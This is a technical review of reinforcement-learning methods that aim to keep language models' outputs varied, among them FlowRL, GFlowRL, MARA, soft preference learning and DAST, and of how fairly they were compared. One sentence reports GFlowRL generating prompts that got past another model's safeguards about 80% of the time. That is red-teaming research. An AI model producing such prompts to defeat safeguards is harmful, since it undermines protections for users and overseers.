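In the simplest test, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100. PPO trained it to give valid numbers but left the distribution heavily skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward, so training did not favour the rare ones. GFlowNet fine-tuning reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one from 3.37 to about 0.0001. The GFlowNet target leaves out the reference model, so numbers the model originally produced more often have no advantage.

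In a more open-ended test, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL to continue passages of web text by one sentence. The reward was the original model's probability for the sentence, raised to a power above one to favour likely continuations. They drew eight samples per prompt and measured the probability of the most likely one and the average embedding distance between them. At low temperatures, the trained model found more probable sentences than diverse beam search, a decoding method that searches for several different continuations. With five times as many candidates, diverse beam search found sentences of comparable probability, but the trained model's sentences were much more varied. The test measured quality by probability under GPT-2, which readers may not care about.

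Hu and colleagues also trained a model to write the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories. GPT-4 rated how well the sentences fitted the stories, giving this model 3.4, compared with 2.7 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.4 for prompting alone. The ratings don't measure whether the model could write several different sentences for the same story.

### FlowRL and the ordinary optimum

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied trajectory balance to long solutions in mathematics and code. They replace the raw reward with the exponential $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and multiply it by the reference probability, which gives the ordinary KL-penalised optimum. Zhu and colleagues write β the other way up and set it to 15, which corresponds to about 0.067 here. A small three-layer network estimates $\log Z$ from the prompt, and training minimises

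$$\left(\log Z + \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that this loss has the same expected gradient, up to scale, as the KL divergence from the policy to the target. Ordinary KL-penalised training reduces the same divergence, as shown earlier. FlowRL's contrast between matching a distribution and maximising reward therefore applies to training with little or no KL penalty, not to KL-penalised training in general.

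Zhu and colleagues ran a version of this loss that standardises rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and divides the two log-probabilities by the response's length to prevent unstable updates. It doesn't divide the reward by length, so for two responses of 1,000 tokens each, a given gap in reward shifts their target log odds 1,000 times as much. This is equivalent to lowering β from 0.067 to about 0.00007, which makes the target much narrower. Two correct answers of equal length still keep their odds under the reference model, but when correct answers differ in length, the target favours the longer ones.

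A broader target can't explain FlowRL's results, then, so they must come from how training moves towards the target. One of the paper's tests supports this. Training reuses responses from a slightly older policy, and FlowRL weights each response by how much its probability has changed since. Removing these weights cut average accuracy in mathematics from 35.6% to 26.7%, below GRPO's 32.5%, even though the target stayed the same.

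The table shows average accuracy for a single attempt.

| Task and model size | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 7B | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 32B | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), 7B | 32.8% | 35.1% | 37.4% |

FlowRL didn't win everywhere. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO.

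The evidence on variety comes from another set of competition problems, AIME 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o-mini compared the solution methods and gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's diversity score. But it included wrong answers in the comparison, and FlowRL's models were right in at most 24% of their attempts, so most of the variety it measured was among wrong solutions.

### Replacing the learned normaliser

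The network that estimates $\log Z$ starts from random values and has only a few hundred training steps to learn. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the network's output with random noise to test whether it learns anything useful. Average accuracy in mathematics was 36.2% with the noise and 35.6% with the network. The network also made training unstable, and 55 of 421 steps in a FlowRL run had extremely large gradients.

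This result makes sense because $\log Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt. If training uses fresh samples and doesn't divide by length, adding a constant to the term inside the square doesn't change the average update. A good estimate of $\log Z$ can therefore make each update less noisy, but it can't change the policy that training moves toward.

GFlowRL therefore estimates $\log Z$ from the group of responses that training already samples:

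$$\log Z \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{R(y_i)}{\beta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses. Substituting this into FlowRL's basic loss gives a familiar update. A response gains probability if its reward minus its KL charge is above the group's average, and loses probability if it is below. Apart from the length adjustment and limits on extreme values, this is ordinary policy training with the KL penalty included in the reward.

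Liu and colleagues prove that the distribution of any policy with zero loss is the KL-penalised optimum, if the loss omits the length adjustment. They add that this doesn't guarantee that training will reach that optimum. They describe the length adjustment as a mild approximation when responses have similar lengths. The target then keeps its form, but the adjustment still multiplies the weight of the reward by the number of tokens.

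GFlowRL's main advantage is stability. It trained models with up to 235 billion parameters, including some on which FlowRL failed. Its 14-billion-parameter model reached a programming contest rating of 2048, beating FlowRL's by 144 points. When it was used to write prompts that get past another model's safeguards, its first attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time on one benchmark and 79.5% on another. These figures don't measure how varied the outputs were.

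### When the policy can't reach the target

Two methods with the same target can produce different policies if neither reaches it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for rewards of 0 or 1. It assumes that the network can represent the reference model but not the ideal target. The choice is then among imperfect policies, and when β is small, even a slight advantage in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety.

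Suppose one policy gives varied answers, is right 98% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference model. Another always gives the same correct answer and has a divergence of 5. The varied policy scores 0.98 − β and the repetitive one scores 1 − 5β, so the repetitive policy wins whenever β is below 0.005. Training would then favour the repetitive policy even if the ideal target contained every correct answer.

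GX-Chen and colleagues are more optimistic because they assume large language models are flexible enough to approximate a target with many modes. If they are right, choosing a better target should be enough; otherwise, the direction in which training measures the model's distance from the target also matters.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the direction of the divergence between the policy and its target. The usual divergence averages over the policy's responses, so a policy can concentrate on one good answer and still score fairly well. Averaging over the target's responses heavily penalises a policy that misses some of them. Reversing the KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model doesn't have this effect, because it changes the target. To reverse the divergence from the target, developers would have to train on samples from the target,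 which they usually can't draw.

Their method, DMPO, approximates this within each group. It gives each response a target share proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$, where α has the same role as β, and compares this with the response's share under the policy. But it calculates the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, which hides most of the imbalance between long texts. If one 500-token story is nine times as likely as another, their averages differ by only 0.004, so DMPO calculates their shares as 50.1% and 49.9%.

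The evidence for DMPO comes mainly from combinatorial problems, such as finding short routes. DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% on a measure of quality relative to near-optimal solutions, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. The higher score suggests that DMPO explores better, but it doesn't show how many different solutions the policy can produce.

### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Inverse probability scaling, which Sinha and colleagues propose, cancels the advantage that common answers have in ordinary training. It divides each answer's reward by its probability under the current policy:

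$$\tilde R(y) = \frac{R(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Training treats the denominator as a constant when calculating the gradient, so the average update is the same as in imitation training where each answer appears in proportion to its reward. Without a KL penalty, the policy stops changing when its probabilities match those proportions, regardless of the probabilities the reference model assigned.

In practice, the method estimates each answer's probability from its share of the group. Suppose a group of eight contains the best of the three earlier answers six times and each of the others once. The best answer's scaled reward is 1.0/0.75, or 1.3. The answer that scores 0.9 gets 7.2, and the mediocre one gets 4.0. Training therefore makes both rare answers more common, including the mediocre one. When the shares reach 42%, 37% and 21%, all three scaled rewards equal 2.4, and training no longer favors any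 answer over the others.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on a grid with four equally good regions. GRPO and FlowRL both converged on one region, while inverse probability scaling covered all four. Its distance from the target distribution was 0.003, versus 0.028 for the other two. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Because the regions have equal rewards, FlowRL's exponential can't explain why it converged on one of them. The starting policy or the training process is a more likely cause. Sinha and colleagues' other tests involve structured sets of hypotheses and molecules.

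Long texts are much harder because almost every sampled story is unique. In a group of eight different stories, each has an estimated probability of one eighth, so the method multiplies every reward by eight. GRPO's standardisation removes that factor, so the method has no effect on training. Using the policy's exact probabilities doesn't help either. A 500-token story has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵¹ if each token has a probability of one half, and small differences in wording would dominate the scaled rewards.

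Developers could instead sort stories into semantic classes and divide each story's score by its class's share of the group. This method would resemble DARLING's bonus and depend on the same kind of classifier, but it would favor rare answers more strongly. If four stories in a group of eight share an excellent idea and score 1, each would receive 2.0. A mediocre story with its own idea and a score of 0.3 would receive 2.4. DARLING would give them 0.57 and 0.3, so it would still rank the excellent stories higher.

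### MARA

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, aims for equal probabilities among good answers without also keeping the mediocre ones. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold τ and leave the reward unchanged below it. Among the responses at or above it, they choose the one that the reference model finds most probable as an anchor, $z$. Every good response then receives

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

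The second term is a bonus for answers that are rare under the reference model. If the reference model makes the anchor nine times as probable as another good answer and β is 0.1, the other answer's bonus is 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22. In the odds formula, this bonus multiplies the rarer answer's odds by nine, which exactly cancels the reference model's preference for the anchor.

The formula also replaces each good answer's own reward with the anchor's, so differences in quality above the threshold disappear. The table shows the effect on the three earlier answers, with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.8. Each cell lists the shares of the answers that score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, in that order. In the middle column, the reference model gives all three the same probability, and the answer that scores 1.0 is the anchor. In the last column, the reference model gives them 10%, 80% and 10%.

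| Target | Equal reference probabilities | Reference favours the 0.9 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to reward | 42%, 37%, 21% | 42%, 37%, 21% |
| KL-penalised optimum | 73%, 27%, 0.5% | 25%, 75%, 0.2% |
| MARA | 50%, 50%, 0.3% | 50%, 50%, 0.1% |

MARA doesn't need a classifier or comparisons between responses. It uses reference probabilities, which are already available when training uses a KL penalty, and implementing it takes only a few lines of code. For open-ended tasks, where the reward scale is unknown, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the scores in each batch.

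However, MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, not of modes. If a heist story can be worded well in 1,000 ways and a ghost story in only 100, the ideal MARA policy writes ten times as many heist stories. The bonus also depends on length. If a 300-token story and a 600-token story both have an average log-probability of −1 per token, the longer one gets a bonus 300β larger. At β = 0.1, that is 30 points, which would overwhelm most reward scales.

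The results on molecules fit this concern. On one drug-design task, MARA increased the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but there's no sign that they covered more kinds. A measure of how many structurally different groups they formed fell from 67 to 59, although the error ranges overlap.

The clearest success with text is the earlier task of printing 1 or 2 at random. In many MARA runs, the model learned to give both digits almost equally often while still following the required format. In this task, each answer has essentially one wording, so balancing probability across texts also balances it across modes.

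The open-ended results come from the earlier Qwen3-1.7B experiment on creative questions. RLOO is the fairest baseline because MARA is RLOO with changed rewards. RLOO is similar to GRPO and compares each response with the average of the others. The "other reward" column shows scores from a reward model that wasn't used in training. The last row reverses the KL penalty.

| Training | Training reward | Other reward | Distinct n-grams | Embedding diversity | Distinct classes |
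|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

On the project's website, GX-Chen and colleagues say MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. The results here support the quality claim well. MARA's training reward was slightly lower than RLOO's, but its independent reward was higher.

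The evidence on diversity is weaker. With the ordinary penalty, MARA added 0.26 distinct classes, but each count has a standard error of about 0.24, so the gain could easily be chance. Embedding diversity fell slightly. With the reversed penalty, MARA added 0.74 classes, roughly twice the standard error of the difference, and embedding diversity hardly changed. The proof that good answers become equally likely covers the ordinary penalty, so it doesn't explain why the reversed version did better. RLOO had removed only 0.13 classes, so there was little lost diversity to recover.

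### How closely do trained models match a target?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from mathematics, code and artificial tasks. FlowRL, DMPO and GFlowRL have no open-ended writing tests among their main results. Only Hu and colleagues' tests on sentence continuations and MARA's tests on creative questions measure the variety of open-ended text. Neither set of tests measures how close the trained policy came to its intended distribution, so a disappointing result could mean that the target was wrong or that training failed to reach it.

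Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured that distance directly in *PosteriorBench*. They sampled 50 million short responses to each of 20 chat prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, then used a simple text search to find responses with a particular feature, such as a swear word or a Chinese character. The target distribution contains only responses with that feature, in the same proportions to one another as in the original model's output. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy for a story reward with a hard threshold approaches the same kind of target.

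Xun and colleagues had a billion responses, so they could compare each trained model with real samples from its target. They measured the KL divergence in both directions to detect missing and overused responses. The 21 tasks involved features that ranged in frequency from one response in ten to one in 100,000. A trained model had to produce the task's feature at least 10% of the time.

In tests, GFlowNet fine-tuning and several other methods that train a model on its own samples were no more efficient than a simpler baseline. The baseline drew responses from the original model, kept those with the target feature and fine-tuned on them. At its largest budget, GFlowNet fine-tuning had a slightly lower divergence in one direction, but by less than one standard error. Most of the large failures came on the rarest features, where the methods found few examples to learn from.

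Even the baseline did not closely match the target. In one comparison, its divergence from the target, averaged over the target's responses, was 3.1 after 3.7 million model calls, so a typical target response was about 22 times less likely under the trained model than it should have been.

Training a model to write stories would be easier than these tasks in one respect, because good stories are usually much more common than one response in 100,000. It would be harder in other respects, partly because a story can run to hundreds of tokens, while PosteriorBench responses have at most 50. Stories would also require a learned reward to identify which ones belong in the target, whereas a text search labels PosteriorBench responses without error.

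## Do these designs beat temperature, KL strength and entropy bonuses?

On PosteriorBench, drawing many samples from the original model and fine-tuning on the useful ones worked about as well as more elaborate methods. Reward designs meant to increase variety also need to be compared with simpler methods. A developer who wants more varied stories can raise the sampling temperature, strengthen the KL penalty or add an entropy bonus, none of which requires a classifier, an embedding model or several reward functions. A new reward design is worth the extra work only if it gives more variety than these controls at the same quality.

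### What the cheap controls change

A temperature of $t$, applied after training, raises the probability of each possible next token to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results to sum to one. When an answer is a single token, this also raises the odds between two answers to the power $1/t$. At $t = 2$, the odds of 58 to 1 that came from a 60/40 split among raters fall to 7.6 to 1, and a 9 to 1 preference inherited from the reference model falls to 3 to 1. Very large leads survive, since odds of a million to one, which an 80/20 split can produce, fall only to 1,000 to 1.

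Raising the temperature causes more trouble in long texts, because it also makes nonsensical tokens more likely at every step. Suppose that at each step ten sensible tokens share 99.9% of the probability and 10,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.1%. At $t = 1$, about a quarter of 300-token stories contain a nonsensical token. At $t = 1.2$, the nonsensical share rises to 1%, or an average of three tokens per story, and at $t = 1.5$ it reaches 9%, or 27 tokens. Real text behaves similarly. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor at $t = 1.4$, one of the printed examples broke down into code fragments and stray names.

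Developers can limit this damage by removing improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. In the example above, min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would remove all the nonsensical tokens even at $t = 3$. A fair test of temperature should therefore include a rule like these.

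A larger KL coefficient β keeps the policy closer to the reference model during training. For three answers that score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 and start with equal probabilities, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 changes their shares from 73%, 27% and 0.5% to about 59%, 36% and 5%. The two good answers become more balanced, but the mediocre one becomes ten times as common. If two answers have equal scores but the reference model produces one nine times as often as the other, raising β doesn't change that ratio.

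An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability across responses, regardless of their quality. With a bonus of weight α and no KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$. At α = 0.1, an excellent response that scores 1 is about 22,000 times as likely as a worthless one that scores 0. That is enough if there are only a few worthless responses, but 22,000 of them would together be as likely as the excellent one, and a language model can write far more than that.

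*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* makes this objection and adds that the bonus can rank policies in the wrong order. A policy that always gives the right answer has a reward of 1 and an entropy of 0. A policy that gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half has a reward of 0.5 and an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. If the bonus's weight, α, is above about 0.72, the second policy scores higher. Many practical versions also calculate entropy separately at each token, so a policy can earn the bonus by rewording the same story.

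### Soft preference learning

The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus. Written out, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the policy's responses, which is high when the policy writes things the reference model finds improbable. A KL penalty with coefficient β therefore pays for spread and charges for unfamiliar responses at the same rate. In soft preference learning, Slocum and colleagues give the two parts separate weights:

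$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary KL-penalised training. Adding an entropy bonus of weight η to that training gives the method's objective with α = β + η, so the method differs from a standard entropy bonus mainly in size. Slocum and colleagues point out that the bonuses common in reinforcement learning are orders of magnitude smaller than theirs.

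To find the optimum, write both entropies as averages over the policy's responses and collect the terms:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \alpha \log \pi(y)\big]$$

Now define a target distribution

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{R(y)/\alpha}$$

Taking its logarithm and multiplying by α gives $R(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = \alpha \log \pi^{*}(y) + \alpha \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

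$$J(\pi) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

which is highest when the policy equals $\pi^{*}$. (The derivation printed in the paper's appendix gives the cross-entropy term the wrong sign, but its final formula agrees with this one.) The odds between two responses are then

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} e^{(R(y_1) - R(y_2))/\alpha}$$

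These are the ordinary odds raised to the power β/α. The ratio α/β therefore works like a temperature, but on whole responses instead of tokens. The table compares this with raising β. The middle column gives the odds between two answers with equal reference probabilities when raters split 60/40. The last column gives the odds between two answers with equal scores when one is nine times as likely as the other under the reference model.

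| Setting | 60/40 split | Nine-to-one reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, β = 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Ordinary training, β = 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Soft preference learning, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 7.6 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Ordinary training, β = 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Soft preference learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

At α = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split, apart from the reference model's remaining influence. Unlike a larger β, a larger α also reduces that influence, but it still makes bad answers more likely. In the example with three answers, α = 0.2 gives the mediocre one the same 5% share as β = 0.2 does.

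Temperature on whole responses has a clear advantage over temperature on tokens because it never changes which of two responses is more likely. Suppose a model opens 60% of its stories in a lighthouse and continues them in ten equally likely ways, so each lighthouse story has a probability of 6%. It opens the other 40% on a bus, with a good continuation 88% of the time and a clumsy one 12% of the time, so the clumsy bus story has a probability of 4.8%. With a token temperature of 2, the clumsy story's probability rises to 12%, more than twice that of any lighthouse story. With a temperature of 2 on whole responses, it rises to only 6.7%, below the 7.5% for each lighthouse story.

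Slocum and colleagues train the policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does. For a pair in which raters preferred $y_1$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

This method needs no reward model, classifier or group of samples, so it takes about as much work as DPO. But each value of α requires a separate training run, whereas a user can change the temperature for each request.

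### What soft preference learning gained

For the main test, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 held-out prompts. They trained soft preference learning models with α/β from 1 to 11 and compared them with a DPO model sampled at temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They also sampled from the DPO model with top-p, top-k and min-p, raising the temperature as far as 4 with min-p, until nearly all the text became incoherent. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three variety measures. Soft preference learning beat ordinary temperature sampling in all nine plots, and beat every sampling method in six. Part of its advantage over ordinary temperature sampling therefore disappears when the DPO model is sampled with a method that removes improbable tokens.

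The quality measures provide little evidence about stories. Arena-Hard's 500 prompts mostly concern programming, business and software. The other two measures are a reward model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the same preference data as the policies, and the cross-entropy with the reference model, which is part of the training objective. The text stays readable at α/β = 2, but the printed samples have faults. One of the doctor stories mentions a Brenden without explaining who he is, and a reply about class and nationality attributes an implausible sentence to the writer Frantz Fanon, with a page number.

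Slocum and colleagues also ran a test on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. They trained another version of Mistral-7B and had it attempt each problem 128 times. The table shows the share of hard problems it solved at least once in GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Training and setting | GSM8K, hard | MATH, hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 1 | 48.8% | 28.0% |
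| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 54.1% | 30.6% |
| DPO, temperature 1.2 | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Soft preference learning, α/β = 1.1 | 58.3% | 29.2% |
| Soft preference learning, α/β = 1.2 | 43.1% | 31.9% |

A small rise in temperature recovers more than half of the gain on GSM8K and about two thirds of it on MATH. The best α/β differs between the two datasets, and the wrong choice for GSM8K would have done worse than plain DPO. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p to both methods, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems and soft preference learning did better on the hard MATH problems. On medium-difficulty problems, DPO at temperature 1 did best throughout.

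### What a fair comparison needs

Results at a single setting can't show whether a reward model design beats temperature, KL strength or entropy bonuses, because any of these controls can trade quality for variety. A fair comparison requires plotting quality against variety for each system over a range of settings, then comparing variety at equal quality.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on the task of listing five words for a story title, picking unusual responses by low probability, rare words or a judge model's choice. In their summary, they report 35.1% more different words than the untrained model for the probability version and 15.7% more for the rare-word version. But where both versions win about 76% of comparisons, they produce about 44 and 43 different words. The large difference appears only at settings where quality is lower.

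The choice of quality measure can also change the result. With the probability criterion, DivPO has the same average ArmoRM score, 0.1645, at ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3. But the ρ = 0.2 model wins 75.9% of comparisons with the untrained model, and the ρ = 0.3 model wins 67.7%. Judged by average score, ρ = 0.3 seems to give ten extra words with no loss of quality, even though its win rate is 8.2 points lower. The average score also makes losses look small. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the model at ρ = 0.3 as only 6.4% lower in quality than DPO, despite a gap of almost 16 points in win rate. A percentage change in a learned score means little when the score's zero point is arbitrary.

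Comparisons should also use the same number of samples for each method, and that number should suit the task. On the hard GSM8K problems, plain DPO was slightly ahead of soft preference learning at 16 attempts (16.9% against 16.3%) but almost 10 points behind at 128. This change occurs because a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt solves it at least once in $N$ attempts with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$. Raising $p$ from 0.5% to 0.7% lifts the result for 128 attempts from 47% to 59%, while lowering $p$ from 50% to 40% on an easy problem makes no visible difference. A higher-temperature model can therefore win at 128 attempts even if it is less likely to solve most problems on a single attempt. That advantage doesn't carry over to someone choosing among five story ideas.

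Each method should also get equal tuning, several training runs and a judge not used in training. If a developer tries eight versions of a new method and only one of the baseline, the new method will probably look better by chance. Repeated runs show how much of a difference comes from the random seed.

### How the published comparisons hold up

The table shows which cheap controls the main comparisons varied. "None shown" means that the published comparison doesn't include that control.

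| Comparison | Temperature | β | Entropy bonus | Quality judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft preference learning and DPO (Slocum and colleagues) | Varied, with three truncation rules | Fixed at 0.1 | Part of the method | GPT-4o-mini, a separate reward model, the reference model |
| DARLING and GRPO (Li and colleagues) | Varied | None shown | None shown | NoveltyBench's quality score |
| DivPO, invented people (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Varied for the untrained model | None shown | None shown | Format check and ArmoRM |
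| DivPO, five-word lists (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Varied for the untrained model | Varied for DPO | None shown | ArmoRM, also used in training |
| DQO and reward-only training (Chen and colleagues) | Varied | None shown | One weight | The training reward model |

The best evidence on open-ended prompts comes from DARLING. Li and colleagues sampled from the untrained, GRPO and DARLING versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. They plotted the number of distinct semantic classes against the benchmark's quality score, which doesn't come from the reward model used in training. At both sizes, DARLING's curve had higher quality and more variety than the others. Raising GRPO's temperature within this range therefore doesn't reproduce DARLING's results.

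That comparison stops at a temperature of 1.2, so it leaves out higher temperatures combined with min-p, which was the strongest competitor to soft preference learning. Its GRPO curve also comes from the version that divides by the standard deviation. In the earlier tests, GRPO without that step came close to DARLING in quality but produced 2.28 classes against DARLING's 5.49. Raising the temperature would have to more than double that count without lowering quality. This seems unlikely, but Li and colleagues don't plot the temperature curve for this version, which would settle it. They also trained only one model per method, so the curves don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

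DivPO's temperature comparison is weaker. For invented people, Lanchantin and colleagues varied the temperature of the untrained Llama model and found that quality dropped sharply as variety rose. But that model was already unreliable at temperature 1, where only 46% of its outputs followed the required format. Varying the temperature of the DPO-trained model, which followed the format 99% of the time, would have been a fairer test. For the five-word lists, they varied both the untrained model's temperature and DPO's β, and DivPO produced more distinct words than either at every level of the ArmoRM score. They also used ArmoRM to choose DivPO's training pairs, so this result shows only that DivPO made a better trade-off between variety and quality as measured by the score it trained on.

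Chen and colleagues compared DQO with training on reward alone by plotting one curve for each method over sampling temperatures and another over training steps. The comparison over training steps is useful because stopping early is another easy way to keep a policy near the reference model. DQO was ahead in both comparisons. But the quality score again came from the reward model used in training, and the conflicting figures for single-response quality make small leads hard to trust.

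The entropy baseline was at a disadvantage because it used a single weight, 0.01, copied from work by Yao and colleagues, who designed the bonus for reasoning problems. DQO's results cover four values of its diversity weight on the Dolly instructions and five in mathematics. On Dolly, the entropy bonus scored 0.75 for distinct four-word sequences and 4.71 for quality, while DQO with a weight of 1.5 scored 0.79 and 5.47. In mathematics, the kind of task the bonus was made for, the two methods were about equally accurate. The entropy bonus solved 77.0% of problems in one attempt and 92.6% in ten, and DQO with a weight of 2 solved 76.7% and 92.7%, with more varied wording. The entropy bonus may therefore have done worse on Dolly because the copied weight was wrong for that task, rather than because entropy bonuses fail on open-ended prompts.

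A DQO training step took about 1% longer than a GRPO step for instructions and 7% longer for stories. Tuning adds more computing time, since each new diversity weight requires another full training run.

The strength of the KL penalty, β, is the least tested of the three controls on open-ended text. Lanchantin and colleagues varied it, as did Sun and colleagues when they tested their curiosity bonus and GX-Chen and colleagues on the task of printing 1 or 2. Slocum and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in all their comparisons, but they mention that raising it from the 0.01 in the training recipe they copied substantially improved their models' mathematics. Baselines that use very small values, such as the 0.001 in DARLING's open-ended runs, may therefore be losing quality as well as variety.

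### Variety from decoding alone

Some methods try to increase variety without training or loss of quality. One of the most recent, from *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026), changes how several responses to the same prompt relate to each other but leaves the probability of each response unchanged.

The method builds on arithmetic sampling. The possible next tokens can be pictured as arcs on a circle, with each arc's length proportional to its token's probability. To draw three responses independently, a program would spin three pointers, which might all land on the same arc. Arithmetic sampling spins one pointer and spaces the other two evenly around the circle. Each pointer is still equally likely to land anywhere, so the expected quality of each response doesn't change, but the three responses are less likely to be the same. The program then divides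 each arc in the same way for the tokens that follow.

Tokens with nearly the same meaning, such as "Christmas" and "christmas", can lie far apart on the circle, so two pointers can select the same idea. Sato's method, DAST, reorders the vocabulary in advance to put similar tokens side by side. The reordering takes 21 seconds to 4 minutes per model, and sampling then takes about 2 microseconds longer per token.

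Sato tested DAST on ProtoQA, a set of survey questions such as what people do before they leave for work. A model gives three answers, and the score measures how much of the survey's most popular answers they cover. On four models with up to 7 billion parameters, arithmetic sampling and DAST covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more than independent sampling. Reordering the vocabulary accounted for at most 0.33 points of this. The answers are a few words long, so the test doesn't show whether the method helps with stories, where many openings can lead to the same plot.

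The claim of no trade-off is correct for the average quality of a response, but the method can't make rare ideas more frequent on average. If a policy writes heist stories 98% of the time and ghost stories 2% of the time, ten responses will contain an average of 0.2 ghost stories, however a program spaces the pointers. The table gives the expected number of different ideas in ten responses. Its last column assumes that each idea occupies a single arc.

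| Policy | Independent sampling | Evenly spaced sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Two ideas, 98% and 2% | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Two ideas, 90% and 10% | 1.65 | 2 |
| Ten equally likely ideas | 6.5 | 10 |

Evenly spaced sampling helps most when the policy is already varied, so it would work well after a training method that restores variety, but it can't replace that training. It also doesn't make the stories more varied when a thousand people each ask for one.

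Prompting can change the balance between ideas. Varying the outline before writing made GPT-5-mini's stories much more diverse with no loss in rated quality. That makes it a stronger competitor to the reward designs than temperature is, but none of the comparisons in the table above includes it. The result may not carry over to other prompting methods, since Li and colleagues cite two broad evaluations in which prompts for diversity often lowered quality.

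### Can the quality scores be trusted?

All of these comparisons depend on a quality score, which may be least reliable for responses that readers disagree about. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) collected 25 independent human ratings for each example in a set of open-ended questions. It found that reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well on responses where individual preferences differed, even when overall quality was similar.

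A judge that always sides with the majority could distort a test by exaggerating how much a varied policy loses. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a heist story to a ghost story and 40% prefer the ghost story. One policy always writes heists, and another writes heists 60% of the time and ghost stories 40% of the time. If readers compared one story from each, choosing at random between two heists, the varied policy would win 46% of the time. With the judge, it would win only 30% of the time, which is 20 points short of an even split instead of 4.

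Judges can also err in favour of variety. EQ-Bench, one of the creative-writing tests Li and colleagues used, has stories scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet against a list of criteria. DARLING's largest advantages over models with similar ratings were on originality and avoiding clichés. Both are reasonable criteria, but they make the rating partly a measure of novelty, so it is weaker evidence that the stories became more varied without getting worse in other respects, such as plot or clarity.

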